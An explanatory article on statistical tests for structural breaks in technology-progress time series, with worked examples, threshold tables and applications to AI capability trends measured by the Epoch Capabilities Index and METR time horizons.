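# Detecting structural breaks in technology progress data when past breaks are few

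## What counts as a break in a technology trend

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a time series (a sequence of measurements ordered by date). A regime is the period between two breaks, when the parameters of the process (its level, its growth rate and the size of its random scatter) stay the same. Econometricians developed many of the methods for finding breaks, and Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review them for linear models. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used such methods to date changes in US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. Researchers who follow technology now use much shorter records to ask whether the pace of progress has changed for good or only appears to have changed in the last few points. Forecasts depend on the answer, because anyone who extends a trend line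 assumes that the current regime will continue.

### An invented series

A hypothetical technology's performance starts at 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every 12 months for six years, reaching 64. It then doubles every 6 months, reaching 256 in year 7 and 1,024 in year 8. This change of pace is hard to see on a chart with a linear scale, because exponential growth looks flat for years and then climbs steeply even when its pace is constant.

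A log scale removes the problem by making every doubling one step of equal height. The first six years become a straight line that rises one step a year, and the later years become a line that rises two. The equation of each line is log₂ y = a + b·t, where y is performance, t is time in years, a is the level at the start and b is the number of doublings a year. The doubling time is 1/b years, which is 12 months when b is 1 and 6 months when b is 2. Analysts usually choose a and b by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line. On this scale, a residual of +1 means that the measurement was twice the value on the line.

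The change in year 6 is a slope change, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate. It is also a kink, because the two lines meet. With clean data, it would be visible without a test. But suppose that measurements typically miss the true value by half a doubling, and that the readings at years 6.5, 7 and 7.5 are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 doublings above the old line. At least four explanations could account for those readings.

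| Height above the old trend, in doublings | Year 6.5 | Year 7 | Year 7.5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | not yet known |
| Slope change in year 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Level shift of one doubling in year 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smooth acceleration since year 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Run of luck, old trend unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A level shift is a one-off jump after which the series grows at its old rate. Here it fits the three readings as well as the slope change does, with squared errors adding up to 0.14 in both cases. Yet by year 9 the slope change puts the technology at eight times its old trend, while the level shift puts it at only twice. Under smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises gradually from 0.75 doublings a year at the start to about 1.6 in year 7.5, with no specific date of change. That curve stays within half a doubling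 of the slope-change line over the whole record, so ordinary scatter can hide the difference.

Luck is a strained explanation for the three errors unless they share a cause, such as a batch of test questions that happened to be easy. Random shocks can also accumulate in a series with what econometricians call a unit root. Each shock moves the level permanently, so the series can drift away from an old trend line and stay away even though its parameters never changed. Hansen considers the tests that distinguish this case from a broken trend to be one of the field's three major innovations.

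The same ambiguity appears in real data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to measures of AI capability. These included a single line, a line with one breakpoint, two separate lines that allowed both a jump and a new slope, and several smooth curves. Where the study found acceleration, several of the accelerating curves predicted later results well, and it could not identify a single growth rate.

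### How analysts build the series

AI has no natural unit of performance. Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but a benchmark can only rank models whose ability is close to its difficulty, because much weaker models all score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so a single benchmark usually can't track a long trend. Two measures avoid this problem and recur throughout the literature on breaks in AI progress.

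The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single capability score, which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. Its statistical model also assigns each benchmark a difficulty, and uses AI models tested on two benchmarks to place both benchmarks on one scale. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150), so the slope of an ECI trend is meaningful only when compared with another slope.

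The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They fit the curve P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where t is the human time for a task, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, β sets the steepness, and h is the horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that it measures how long an AI system can work unattended.

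Analysts plot the time horizon on a log scale and the ECI on a linear scale. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on either plot meant roughly exponential growth in the time horizon.

How analysts assemble a technology progress series affects what a break test can find. They usually keep only record-setting results, because they want to know what the best available system can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took a running maximum over the scores of 149 models, which left 17 points. Errors also enter such a series unevenly, because a model whose score is too high is more likely to set a record and stay in, while one whose score is too low tends to drop out.

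Records also arrive irregularly. In Epoch AI's later list, GPT-4 held the ECI record from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it at the end of February 2024, and three more records followed by 20 June. If the pace of progress had changed in the summer of 2023, this series would not have shown it until the next year. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, which is why Epoch AI's analysts repeated their 2026 comparison on data interpolated daily between records. METR evaluates the models its staff have capacity for, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

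Whether a trend appears to break can also depend on the vertical axis. Epoch AI fits all ECI scores jointly, so new results can shift the scores of old models, but these shifts are small. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one. More fundamentally, the essay *General capability* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the ECI's axis, much as they do for IQ points. This matters more for gradual breaks than for sharp ones, because smoothly stretching an axis can turn a gently accelerating curve into a straight line but can't remove a sharp corner. With 17 noisy points, it is hard to tell a gentle curve from a sharp corner.

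Changes to the test itself can distort a trend even more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models themselves had not changed. (The two doubling times were based on overlapping but not identical sets of models.) METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but a reader who combined old values for early models with new values for recent ones could easily create a false break in the trend. A test suite can also run out of hard tasks, which would make progress appear to slow. METR considers measurements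 above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite.

### Whether it broke, when, and whether it will last

In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) treats detecting breaks, estimating them and forecasting after them as separate tasks. People who argue about technology trends often conflate them.

To decide whether a break occurred, an analyst asks whether two regimes describe the whole record better than one. The analyst can be fairly confident that a break occurred and still have little idea when. In the fit to 17 ECI records, the 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. There may not even be a good answer to when the break occurred, since Epoch AI points out in its account of the method behind the index that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with a single breakpoint allows.

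Whether a break has occurred is a separate question from whether the new trend will last. Past data alone cannot answer the second question, because the answer depends on what caused the change and whether that cause can keep operating. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, accepts that time horizons began to grow much faster after the start of 2024, but expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

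### How a test can be wrong

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the analyst tries to discredit. For breaks, this is usually that one trend line holds for the entire record. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they are more flexible, so a better fit is not enough to show a break. The analyst calculates how often chance would produce an improvement at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. This frequency is the p-value, and if it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the analyst reports a break.

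Kwa and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o3 lay above the long-run trend in time horizons with p = 0.006, so a deviation that large would occur about six times in a thousand if the trend still held. They took this single point as only a hint that progress had sped up. They had low confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models fell within those years.

A test can report a break where there is none or miss a real one. The threshold sets the probability of the first error, called the false positive rate. At 5%, a test will report a break in about fifty of every thousand records that have none. Power is the probability that a test detects a real break of a given size. The threshold alone does not guarantee it, because power also depends on how large the break is, how much the points scatter and how many of them lie on each side of the break. If a test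 has 30% power against a doubling of the growth rate, it will miss seven in ten such doublings, so a result of "no break" gives very little information about whether one occurred.

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an estimate as a range. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time of the time horizon at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh data, about 95% of the intervals built by a sound 95% method would contain the true value. Kwa and colleagues built their interval by resampling their tasks and runs 10,000 times and measuring how much the estimate moved. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks were sampled, but not the possibility that one straight line is the wrong description. They attribute most of their uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month horizon to future changes in the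 trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work.

### Few points and few episodes

Data on technology can be scarce in two senses, with quite different remedies. There may be few data points around one break. In the invented series three readings followed the change in year 6, too few to separate a slope change from a level shift. Monthly readings would have supplied eighteen over the same year and a half, and if their errors were independent, the two explanations would soon have come apart. (For AI the gain is smaller than this suggests, because testing the same handful of models more often does not produce new models.)

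There may also be few past episodes, where an episode is one occurrence of a break. This technology had one episode in seven and a half years, which is compatible with a break every couple of years or once a century. Measuring it daily over the same period would, at best, reveal small breaks that the yearly readings had hidden.

When past breaks are few, test results are hard to interpret even for a well-measured series. Suppose analysts apply a test with 30% power and a 5% false positive rate to a thousand technology records, a hundred of which contain a break. The test will detect 30 of the real breaks and report another 45 among the 900 unbroken records, so most of its reports will be wrong. If 500 of the records contain a break, the test will detect 150 and report 25 false ones, so only one report in seven will be wrong. The reliability of a reported break therefore depends on how common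 breaks are, which analysts can learn only from past breaks, either in the same technology or in others they are willing to treat as similar.

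## How the tests for breaks work

Most tests for a structural break check whether two trend lines fit a record better than one by more than chance could plausibly explain. How large the improvement must be depends heavily on how the analyst chose the break date.

### A date fixed in advance

*Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) gives the simplest test. It applies when the analyst has a reason, such as a change in the law, to suspect a particular date before looking at the data. The analyst fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared residuals to get S₁, then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date and adds up the squared residuals from both to get S₂.

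If there was no break, the whole fall from S₁ to S₂ comes from fitting noise. Each coefficient absorbs, on average, an amount of the residual sum equal to the variance of the noise, σ². One line has two coefficients, a level and a slope, so S₁ averages (n − 2)σ². Two lines have four, so S₂ averages (n − 4)σ². The fall therefore averages 2σ², and half of it is an estimate of σ². Dividing S₂ by n − 4 gives another estimate. Chow's statistic is the ratio of the two:

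F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

Without a break, F tends to lie near 1. A break raises S₁ but not S₂, so it makes F larger. (If each line has k coefficients, k replaces the 2 and 2k replaces the 4.)

Suppose an analyst has 16 measurements of a technology on a log scale. One straight line leaves a sum of squared residuals, S₁, of 10, and two lines leave a sum, S₂, of 6. F is the reduction per extra coefficient, 4/2, divided by the remaining sum per degree of freedom, 6/12, which gives 4.0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F exceeds 3.89 in only 5% of records without a break, so the analyst can report a break at the 5% level. The p-value for two straight lines fitted to n measurements is (S₂/S₁) raised to the power (n − 4)/2, which here is 0.6⁶, or 0.047.

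This test allows the level and the slope to change together, and a high F does not show which of them did. An analyst who assumes a kink, where the two lines must meet, needs only one extra coefficient. Suppose the best kinked line leaves a residual sum of 6.5. F is then 3.5 divided by 6.5/13, or 7.0, against a threshold of 4.67, and the p-value falls to about 0.02. The kink fits slightly worse than two free lines but gives stronger evidence of a break because it requires one fewer coefficient. Casini and Perron point out more generally that valid restrictions make tests more powerful. But if the technology made a one-off jump, the restriction is false, and forcing the lines to meet can hide the jump.

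Chow's comparison also needs enough points on each side of the date to fit a line. In *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, Andrews (2003) developed a separate method for changes so recent that only a few points follow them.

### A date found by searching

Analysts of technology trends usually notice a bend in a chart and then test for a break there. Even if they run only one test, they have in effect compared all the dates on the chart and picked the one where the F statistic is likely to be largest.

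Quandt (1960) made this search explicit in *Tests of the Hypothesis That a Linear Regression System Obeys Two Separate Regimes*, which proposed computing a break statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest. When the statistic is F, this is the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, or least upper bound). F rises as S₂ falls, so F is largest at the date where two lines fit best. Analysts use that date as their estimate of the break date.

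The search must exclude dates near the ends of the record, because a line through two points fits them exactly and has no residuals. Hansen recommends trimming 15% of the record at each end. With 16 points, at least three must fall on each side of the break, which leaves 11 candidate dates.

If the tests at those 11 dates were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by chance in 43% of records without a break. They are far from independent, because moving the date by one place transfers only one point from one line to the other. The actual false positive rate is between 5% and 43%, and calculating it requires the distribution of the maximum test statistic. Textbook theory does not supply that distribution because, as *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains, the break date is a parameter only if there is a break.

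Andrews derived the distribution for long records whose explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If there is no break, k times the sup-F statistic behaves like the largest value of

‖B(π)‖² / [π(1 − π)]

as π runs over the candidate dates. Here π is the fraction of the record that lies before the date, and B(π) is a set of k independent Brownian bridges, which are random paths that start and end at zero. For a change in an average, the bridge has a concrete meaning. It is the running total of the residuals, which also starts and ends at zero. The denominator corrects for the fact that such a path wanders furthest in the middle.

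Andrews found the thresholds by simulating these paths. A corrected table, which Andrews (2003) published under the same title, used 100,000 simulations in place of 10,000. It fixed the values for eight coefficients, which had been too low. The corrected 5% thresholds, converted to the scale of F, show the cost of searching:

| Dates searched | One coefficient can change | Two coefficients can change |
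|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 2.99 |
| Middle 70% of the record (15% trimming) | 8.68 | 5.86 |
| Middle 90% of the record (5% trimming) | 9.71 | 6.40 |

Searching for the break date nearly doubles the threshold when there are two coefficients and 15% trimming. The 16-point record, with its F of 4.0, passes the test for a date fixed in advance but fails the test for a searched date, even at the 10% level, where the threshold is 5.00. To pass at 5%, the two lines would need a residual sum of squares of about 5.1, whereas 6.07 was low enough for the fixed date.

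The amount of trimming can also determine whether a result is significant. For the same data and estimated date, an F statistic of 6.1 in the middle of the record is significant with 15% trimming but not with 5%. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* proposes tests that need no trimming, but Casini and Perron report that tests of this type usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

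### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss both breaks when there are two. If growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, no single date divides the record into two straight pieces, and splitting it at any one date may improve the fit very little.

Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, estimate all the break dates together, by finding the division of the record that leaves the smallest total of squared residuals. Trying every division quickly becomes impractical, since five breaks can divide 200 points in about 2.5 billion ways. But these divisions keep reusing the same stretches of data, and 200 points contain only 20,100 stretches. The algorithm finds the residual sum of each stretch once and then builds up the answer from shorter records to longer ones:

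C(j, t) = the minimum over s of [C(j − 1, s) + S(s + 1, t)]

C(j, t) is the smallest residual sum for the first t points with j breaks, and S(s + 1, t) is the residual sum of one line through points s + 1 to t. The best division with two breaks consists of a last regime and the best one-break division of the points before it. Computer scientists call this technique dynamic programming.

Searching a record of 16 points is fast, because only 35 ways of placing three breaks leave at least three points in each regime. The problem is that a model with three breaks estimates 11 numbers (eight coefficients and three break dates) from only 16 measurements.

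To decide how many breaks to include, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a double maximum test. It compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five, using a threshold adjusted for considering several possible numbers of breaks. If the test indicates instability, the analyst tests whether adding one more break in any of the current regimes reduces the residual sum enough to justify it, and repeats this until no further break is justified. Using only the second procedure can fail when growth speeds up and then slows again, because no single break reduces the residual sum enough and the procedure stops at the first step.

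A common shortcut is to find the largest break first, split the record there and search each part. Casini and Perron cite a proof by Yang (2017) that the guarantee behind this shortcut fails for linear trends. The standard Bai–Perron method can't fit a kink, as the software company Estima warns its users, because it estimates each regime separately and doesn't require the trend lines to meet.

The meaning of "break date" varies. Bai and Perron use the last date of the old regime, while EViews' *Least Squares with Breakpoints* uses the first date of the new one. The difference is trivial in monthly data but can be large in a frontier series. For example, almost a year passed between GPT-4's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the next one.

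### What AIC and BIC charge for a date

Instead of testing, an analyst can compare models by an information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with q estimated parameters and a residual sum S, they are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2q

BIC = n ln(S/n) + q ln n

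and the model with the lower score wins. In the 16-point record, moving from one line to two lowers the first term by 16 ln(10/6), or 8.17. If the analyst counts only the two extra coefficients, the penalty rises by 4 under AIC and 5.55 under BIC, so both favour a break. If the analyst also counts the break date as a parameter, the penalties rise by 6 and 8.32. AIC still favours a break, but BIC now narrowly favours a single line. The verdict of BIC thus depends on a bookkeeping choice that a published chart may not disclose.

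Each rule amounts to a threshold for F, so the rules can be compared with the tests. The table includes AICc, a version of AIC whose penalty is heavier when the record is short.

| Rule, for 16 points | Smallest F that favours two lines, date not counted | Smallest F that favours two lines, date counted |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.70 | 2.73 |
| BIC | 2.49 | 4.09 |
| AICc | 3.89 | 7.81 |

For comparison, the sup-F threshold was 5.86. If the break date is not counted as a parameter, an analyst who fixed the date in advance would still choose two lines over one in 22% of records without a break when using AIC, and in 12.5% when using BIC. Searching for the date raises both rates.

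Counting the break date as a parameter only partly corrects for having searched for it. In long records, the fall in n ln(S/n) is close to k times F. On that scale, searching for the date raises the 5% threshold in Andrews's table from 5.97 to 11.72, an increase of 5.75. AIC adds a penalty of only 2 for the date, and BIC adds 2.8 when there are 16 points. These penalties are the same whether the analyst searched 3 dates or 11. Neither criterion penalizes the analyst for trying other models and leaving them out of the comparison, such as a smooth curve or a different vertical axis.

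An information criterion is still useful for ranking many descriptions of a record, including curves that no break test covers. But it doesn't provide a false positive rate, which has to be calculated separately. In simulations that Casini and Perron review, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than the usual criteria did. Casini and Perron also point to criteria that Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj (2011) designed for break models.

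### When the published thresholds are wrong

All of these thresholds rest on assumptions, and technology records often violate several at once. The most damaging violation is usually serial correlation, in which neighbouring errors resemble each other. For example, successive AI models from one developer may share training data that happens to suit a benchmark. They would then all score above the underlying trend, and that run of similar errors would look like a new regime.

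If each error equals a fraction ρ of the previous error plus independent noise, the F statistic for a fixed date in a long record is too large by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so an F of 4.0 is equivalent to only about 1.3 with independent errors.

Analysts can correct for this by estimating the correlation and adjusting the statistic, but Casini and Perron warn that the adjusted tests still detect false breaks too often when the correlation is strong. The correction is especially unreliable for short records. When the true ρ is 0.5, estimates from the residuals of a trend line through 16 points average only about 0.25. A real but unmodelled break also leaves long runs of residuals on one side of the line. These runs look like serial correlation, so correcting for them may remove the evidence of the break.

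The second problem is that Andrews's table assumes stationary explanatory variables, and calendar time is not stationary because it only increases. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the tests to trends. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) tabulated thresholds for a straight trend line with up to five breaks. For one break and 5% trimming, Kurozumi's threshold is 6.85 on the F scale, compared with 6.40 in Andrews's table. The difference is modest, but using Andrews's table for a trend makes the test too likely to report a break.

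The length of the record also matters, because both tables give thresholds for very long records. For a date fixed in advance, the long-record threshold is 3.00, while the exact value for 16 points is 3.89. A searched date needs a similar adjustment, so 5.86 is probably too low for the 16-point example. A crude alternative is to divide the 5% among the 11 candidate dates, which gives a threshold of 8.7 and keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% if the errors are independent and normal. The correct threshold for this record is therefore probably between 5.9 and 8.7, and an F of 4.0 is below that range.

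In simulations for an earlier version of the same work, Kurozumi (2012) found that most of the trend tests had false positive rates close to 5% with 120 points. That was the shortest series he tried, and it is about seven times as long as the list of 17 ECI records, so the result is only limited evidence that the false positive rates would stay close to 5% on that list.

A change in the size of the errors can also distort a test for a change in the trend. Casini and Perron describe the distortion as potentially severe. It could easily arise in a technology record whose early measurements were less precise than its later ones.

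### Random walks that look like breaks

In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a constant and a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ

A series with a unit root wanders above or below any straight line for long stretches, even if its growth rate, μ, never changes, so two lines usually fit it much better than one. Casini and Perron warn that sup-F tests also reject stability when the errors follow a random walk, even if no coefficient has changed.

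How strongly the three late readings in the invented series point to a break depends on whether errors fade or persist. The readings lay 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 doublings above the old trend. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, their average of 1.0 is about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Suppose instead that the readings are exact but the technology receives permanent shocks with a standard deviation of half a doubling over a year. After a year and a half, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 0.61 doublings, so the last reading is only about 2.1 standard deviations from zero. Both calculations treat the old trend and the break date as known, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

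A series that moved steadily around a broken trend line could also be mistaken for a random walk, because early tests for random walks took a single unbroken line as the alternative. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed the trends in US economic series to break at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, and rejected the random walk for most of the series.

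Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, objected that Perron had chosen those dates after seeing the data. They repeated the analysis with a search over all dates and the higher thresholds that a search requires, and found weaker evidence against random walks for several series. Their objection also applies to anyone who looks at a chart of AI progress and then dates a break to a famous model release.

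Casini and Perron describe two later tests that have nearly the same thresholds whether the errors fade or accumulate. Harvey and colleagues (2009) take a weighted average of two statistics, one computed from the levels of the series, which suits errors that fade, and one from its period-to-period changes, which suits a random walk. Perron and Yabu (2009) first estimate how much of each shock persists into the next period. If the estimate is within 1/√n of 1, they set it to exactly 1 and treat the series as a random walk. In a long record, this affects only estimates very close to 1. With 16 points, 1/√n is 0.25, so any estimate of 0.75 or more is treated as a random walk. The test remains usable, but the data have little influence on which case it applies.

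### Thresholds from a bootstrap

When no published table fits a record, an analyst can simulate the threshold. The general idea is to create many artificial records that have no break, run the same search on each and see how large the maximum gets by luck. Hansen recommends a version called the fixed regressor bootstrap, which for a trend line works as follows:

1. Fit the trend model to the real record, and save the measurement dates and the residuals.
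2. Create an artificial record with the same dates. Draw each value from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the size of the real residual at that date. There is no need to add the trend back, because the break statistic is the same with or without it.
3. Compute the break statistic at every candidate date in the artificial record, with the same trimming as before, and save the largest value.
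4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Count how often the artificial maximum was at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value, and the value that only 5% of the artificial maxima exceed is the 5% threshold.

The artificial records use the real dates, so the procedure accounts for the trend. It also accounts for errors whose size varies over time and, according to Hansen, greatly reduces excess false positives in short records.

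His own example shows that the correction can matter even with far more than 16 points. He searched about 200 quarters of US output data for a change in a forecasting equation with seven coefficients. The published thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break, but the bootstrap gave 0.106. When he tested for a change in the size of the equation's errors instead, both methods found strong evidence, with p-values of 0.002 from the published thresholds and 0.000 from the bootstrap. The estimated date of that break was late 1983, when US growth became much steadier.

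Hansen's example also shows why a precise date estimate is poor evidence that a break occurred. For the doubtful change in the forecasting equation, a standard method gave a 90% interval for the break date from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. But that method assumes that a break exists and is reasonably large. An alternative by Elliott and Müller, which is more reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to the end of the record in 2011.

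The bootstrap's result depends on how the artificial series are generated. Hansen's version assumes that errors are not serially correlated. If they may be, the analyst can generate artificial errors with the estimated correlation, though the estimate will tend to be too low in a short series. Generating random walks with drift would show how often the search finds a break in a series whose shocks accumulate. For a frontier series, the analyst should also reproduce how record scores are selected, by simulating scores for all the models and keeping the running maximum before searching for a break. If a result holds in one of these versions but not another, the conclusion depends on an assumption about the errors that can seldom be tested with 16 points.

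### Models in which breaks recur

A break test checks past data for breaks but does not estimate the probability that the trend will break again. To include future breaks in a forecast, an analyst needs a model of how breaks arise.

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* (Hamilton, 1989) proposed a model in which the economy alternates between regimes with different growth rates. The probability of switching in any period depends only on the current regime, which makes this a Markov-switching model. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of each regime and updates it after every new measurement, according to how likely that measurement would be under that regime.

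Suppose a technology has been in a slow regime, where growth averages 0.5 doublings per half-year, and can switch to a fast regime, where it averages 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.25 in both. A reading of 1.0 is 7.4 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. If the chance of a switch is 5% per half-year in either direction, three such readings in a row raise the probability of the fast regime to 28%, then 76%, then 95%. If the chance is 1%, the same readings give 7%, 38% and 82%. The model therefore takes longer to detect a break when the assumed chance of a switch is lower.

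The model estimates the chance of leaving a regime by dividing the number of exits by the number of periods spent there. Because the regimes are hidden, it uses expected counts, based on the probability of each regime in each period. Hamilton applied the method to US output from the early 1950s to 1984, a period with seven recessions, so he had several switches in each direction to learn from.

The invented technology spent 12 half-years in its slow regime and left once, which suggests a switching probability of 1 in 12 per half-year. It then spent three half-years in its fast regime without leaving, so the estimated chance of leaving is zero. Taken literally, the fitted model predicts that the acceleration will last forever, based on only a year and a half without a slowdown.

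Hamilton's model also assumes that old regimes return. This assumption suits booms and recessions better than technology, where a new growth rate may have no precedent. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) drops it. In the paper's model, every break starts a new regime, whose parameters come from a common distribution. The model estimates that distribution from past regimes, and it estimates the probability of a break from how long those regimes lasted. To forecast, it simulates many futures, some of which contain new breaks, and averages over them. The paper applies the model to US Treasury bill rates.

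This is a Bayesian model, so it begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. With few past breaks, the prior matters a great deal. In a simplified version, breaks have the same unknown probability in every half-year. One analyst starts by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. Another starts with an average of 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19). After seeing the same record, they disagree about the chance of at least one break in the next two years:

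| Record | All probabilities equally likely at first | Average of 5% at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 break in 15 half-years | 37% | 20% |
| 10 breaks in 150 half-years | 26% | 23% |

Breaks were equally frequent in both records, but ten of them nearly settle the disagreement and one does not.

The same shortage affects forecasts of the growth rate in a new regime. The invented technology has had two growth rates, 1 and 2 doublings a year. If growth rates across regimes follow a normal distribution, those two values give a 95% prediction interval for the next one of −9.5 to 12.5 doublings a year. With ten past regimes and the same average and spread, the interval would be about −0.2 to 3.2. A Bayesian model fitted to two regimes can give a narrower interval than the first, but most of the extra precision comes from its prior.

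## How often the tests detect a real break: calculations and simulations

A test's significance threshold fixes its false positive rate but not its power, which is the probability that it detects a real break. In the simplest case, analysts can calculate power with a short formula. In more complicated cases, they run Monte Carlo simulations, in which they generate thousands of artificial records with a known break and count how often the test finds it.

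### A kink at a known midpoint

Suppose n evenly spaced measurements cover T years, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and the growth rate changes by d at a known date halfway through. The analyst fits a kinked line:

y = a + b·t + d·(t − T/2)₊ + error

The term (t − T/2)₊ is zero before the midpoint and equals the number of years since the midpoint afterwards. A single straight line can imitate part of this term, and that part carries no information about d. Subtracting it leaves a shallow V:

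(|t − T/2| − T/4) / 2

The V is positive at both ends of the record and negative in the middle. The estimate of d is therefore a comparison of the ends with the middle, and points a quarter of the way in from either end contribute almost nothing. The square of the V averages T²/192, so its sum over n points is nT²/192. The variance of a least-squares coefficient is σ² divided by that sum, which gives

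standard error of d = √192 · σ / (T√n) ≈ 13.9σ / (T√n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a break when the estimated change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To detect a break 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, for a total of 2.80 standard errors, or about 39σ/(T√n).

For example, a technology with a four-year record might grow by one doubling a year and then speed up to two, so that d is 1. Measurements are typically off by half a doubling, as in the invented series.

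| Points in four years | Change needed for 80% power, in doublings a year | Power against a doubled growth rate, σ known | Same, σ estimated from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.53 | 45% | about 35% |
| 20 | 1.08 | 73% | about 68% |
| 40 | 0.77 | 95% | about 94% |

With ten points, the test detects a doubling of the growth rate less than half the time, even though the analyst knows exactly where the break is. Halving the smallest change that a test can detect requires four times as many points over the same period, or the same number of points spread over twice as many years. A longer record usually has more points as well, so waiting helps more than measuring more often.

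### Breaks off centre, unknown dates and correlated errors

People usually care most about a break that has only just happened, which is the hardest kind to detect. If a fraction π of the record lies before the kink, the standard error becomes

√3 · σ / (T√n · [π(1 − π)]^1.5)

With 20 points over four years, the test detects a doubling of the growth rate 73% of the time if the kink is at the midpoint. That falls to 26% when 80% of the record lies before the kink, and to 9% when 90% does, which is not much higher than the test's 5% false positive rate.

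Searching for an unknown break date reduces power because it raises the threshold for detection. With Andrews's table for one changing coefficient and 15% trimming, the threshold would rise from 1.96 standard errors to 2.95, and the chance of detecting the break would fall from 73% to about 36%. The loss is probably smaller for a kink, because lines that bend at neighbouring dates are almost identical, so the search creates fewer separate opportunities for a false detection than the table assumes.

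Correlated errors also reduce power. When each error carries over half of the previous one, 20 points give roughly as much information about the slope as seven independent ones. The power to detect a break at the midpoint drops to about 32% once the analyst has corrected the test's threshold for this correlation. Measuring more often may not recover much of the lost power, because measurements closer together in time tend to share more of their error.

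### Simulations with 50 and 100 observations

The theory behind tests for several breaks describes very long records, so Bai and Perron (2006), in *Multiple Structural Change Models*, simulated how their tests, confidence intervals for break dates and ways of choosing the number of breaks behave in finite ones. Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, reported that the approach works well in large samples, but that in smaller ones its false positive rate and power differ substantially from their theoretical values. They proposed simulating new thresholds each time an analyst tests a record. This did substantially better for most kinds of data with as few as 50 observations, about three times the length of the list of 17 ECI records.

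El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, directly measured how much less often tests detect a break when they have to search for its date. Each of their artificial records had 100 observations, with a single change in a regression coefficient exactly halfway through. The tests searched for the change between the 16th and the 85th observation. They tried 100 sizes of break, with 10,000 records for each size, and generated another 100,000 records with no break to check the false positive rates.

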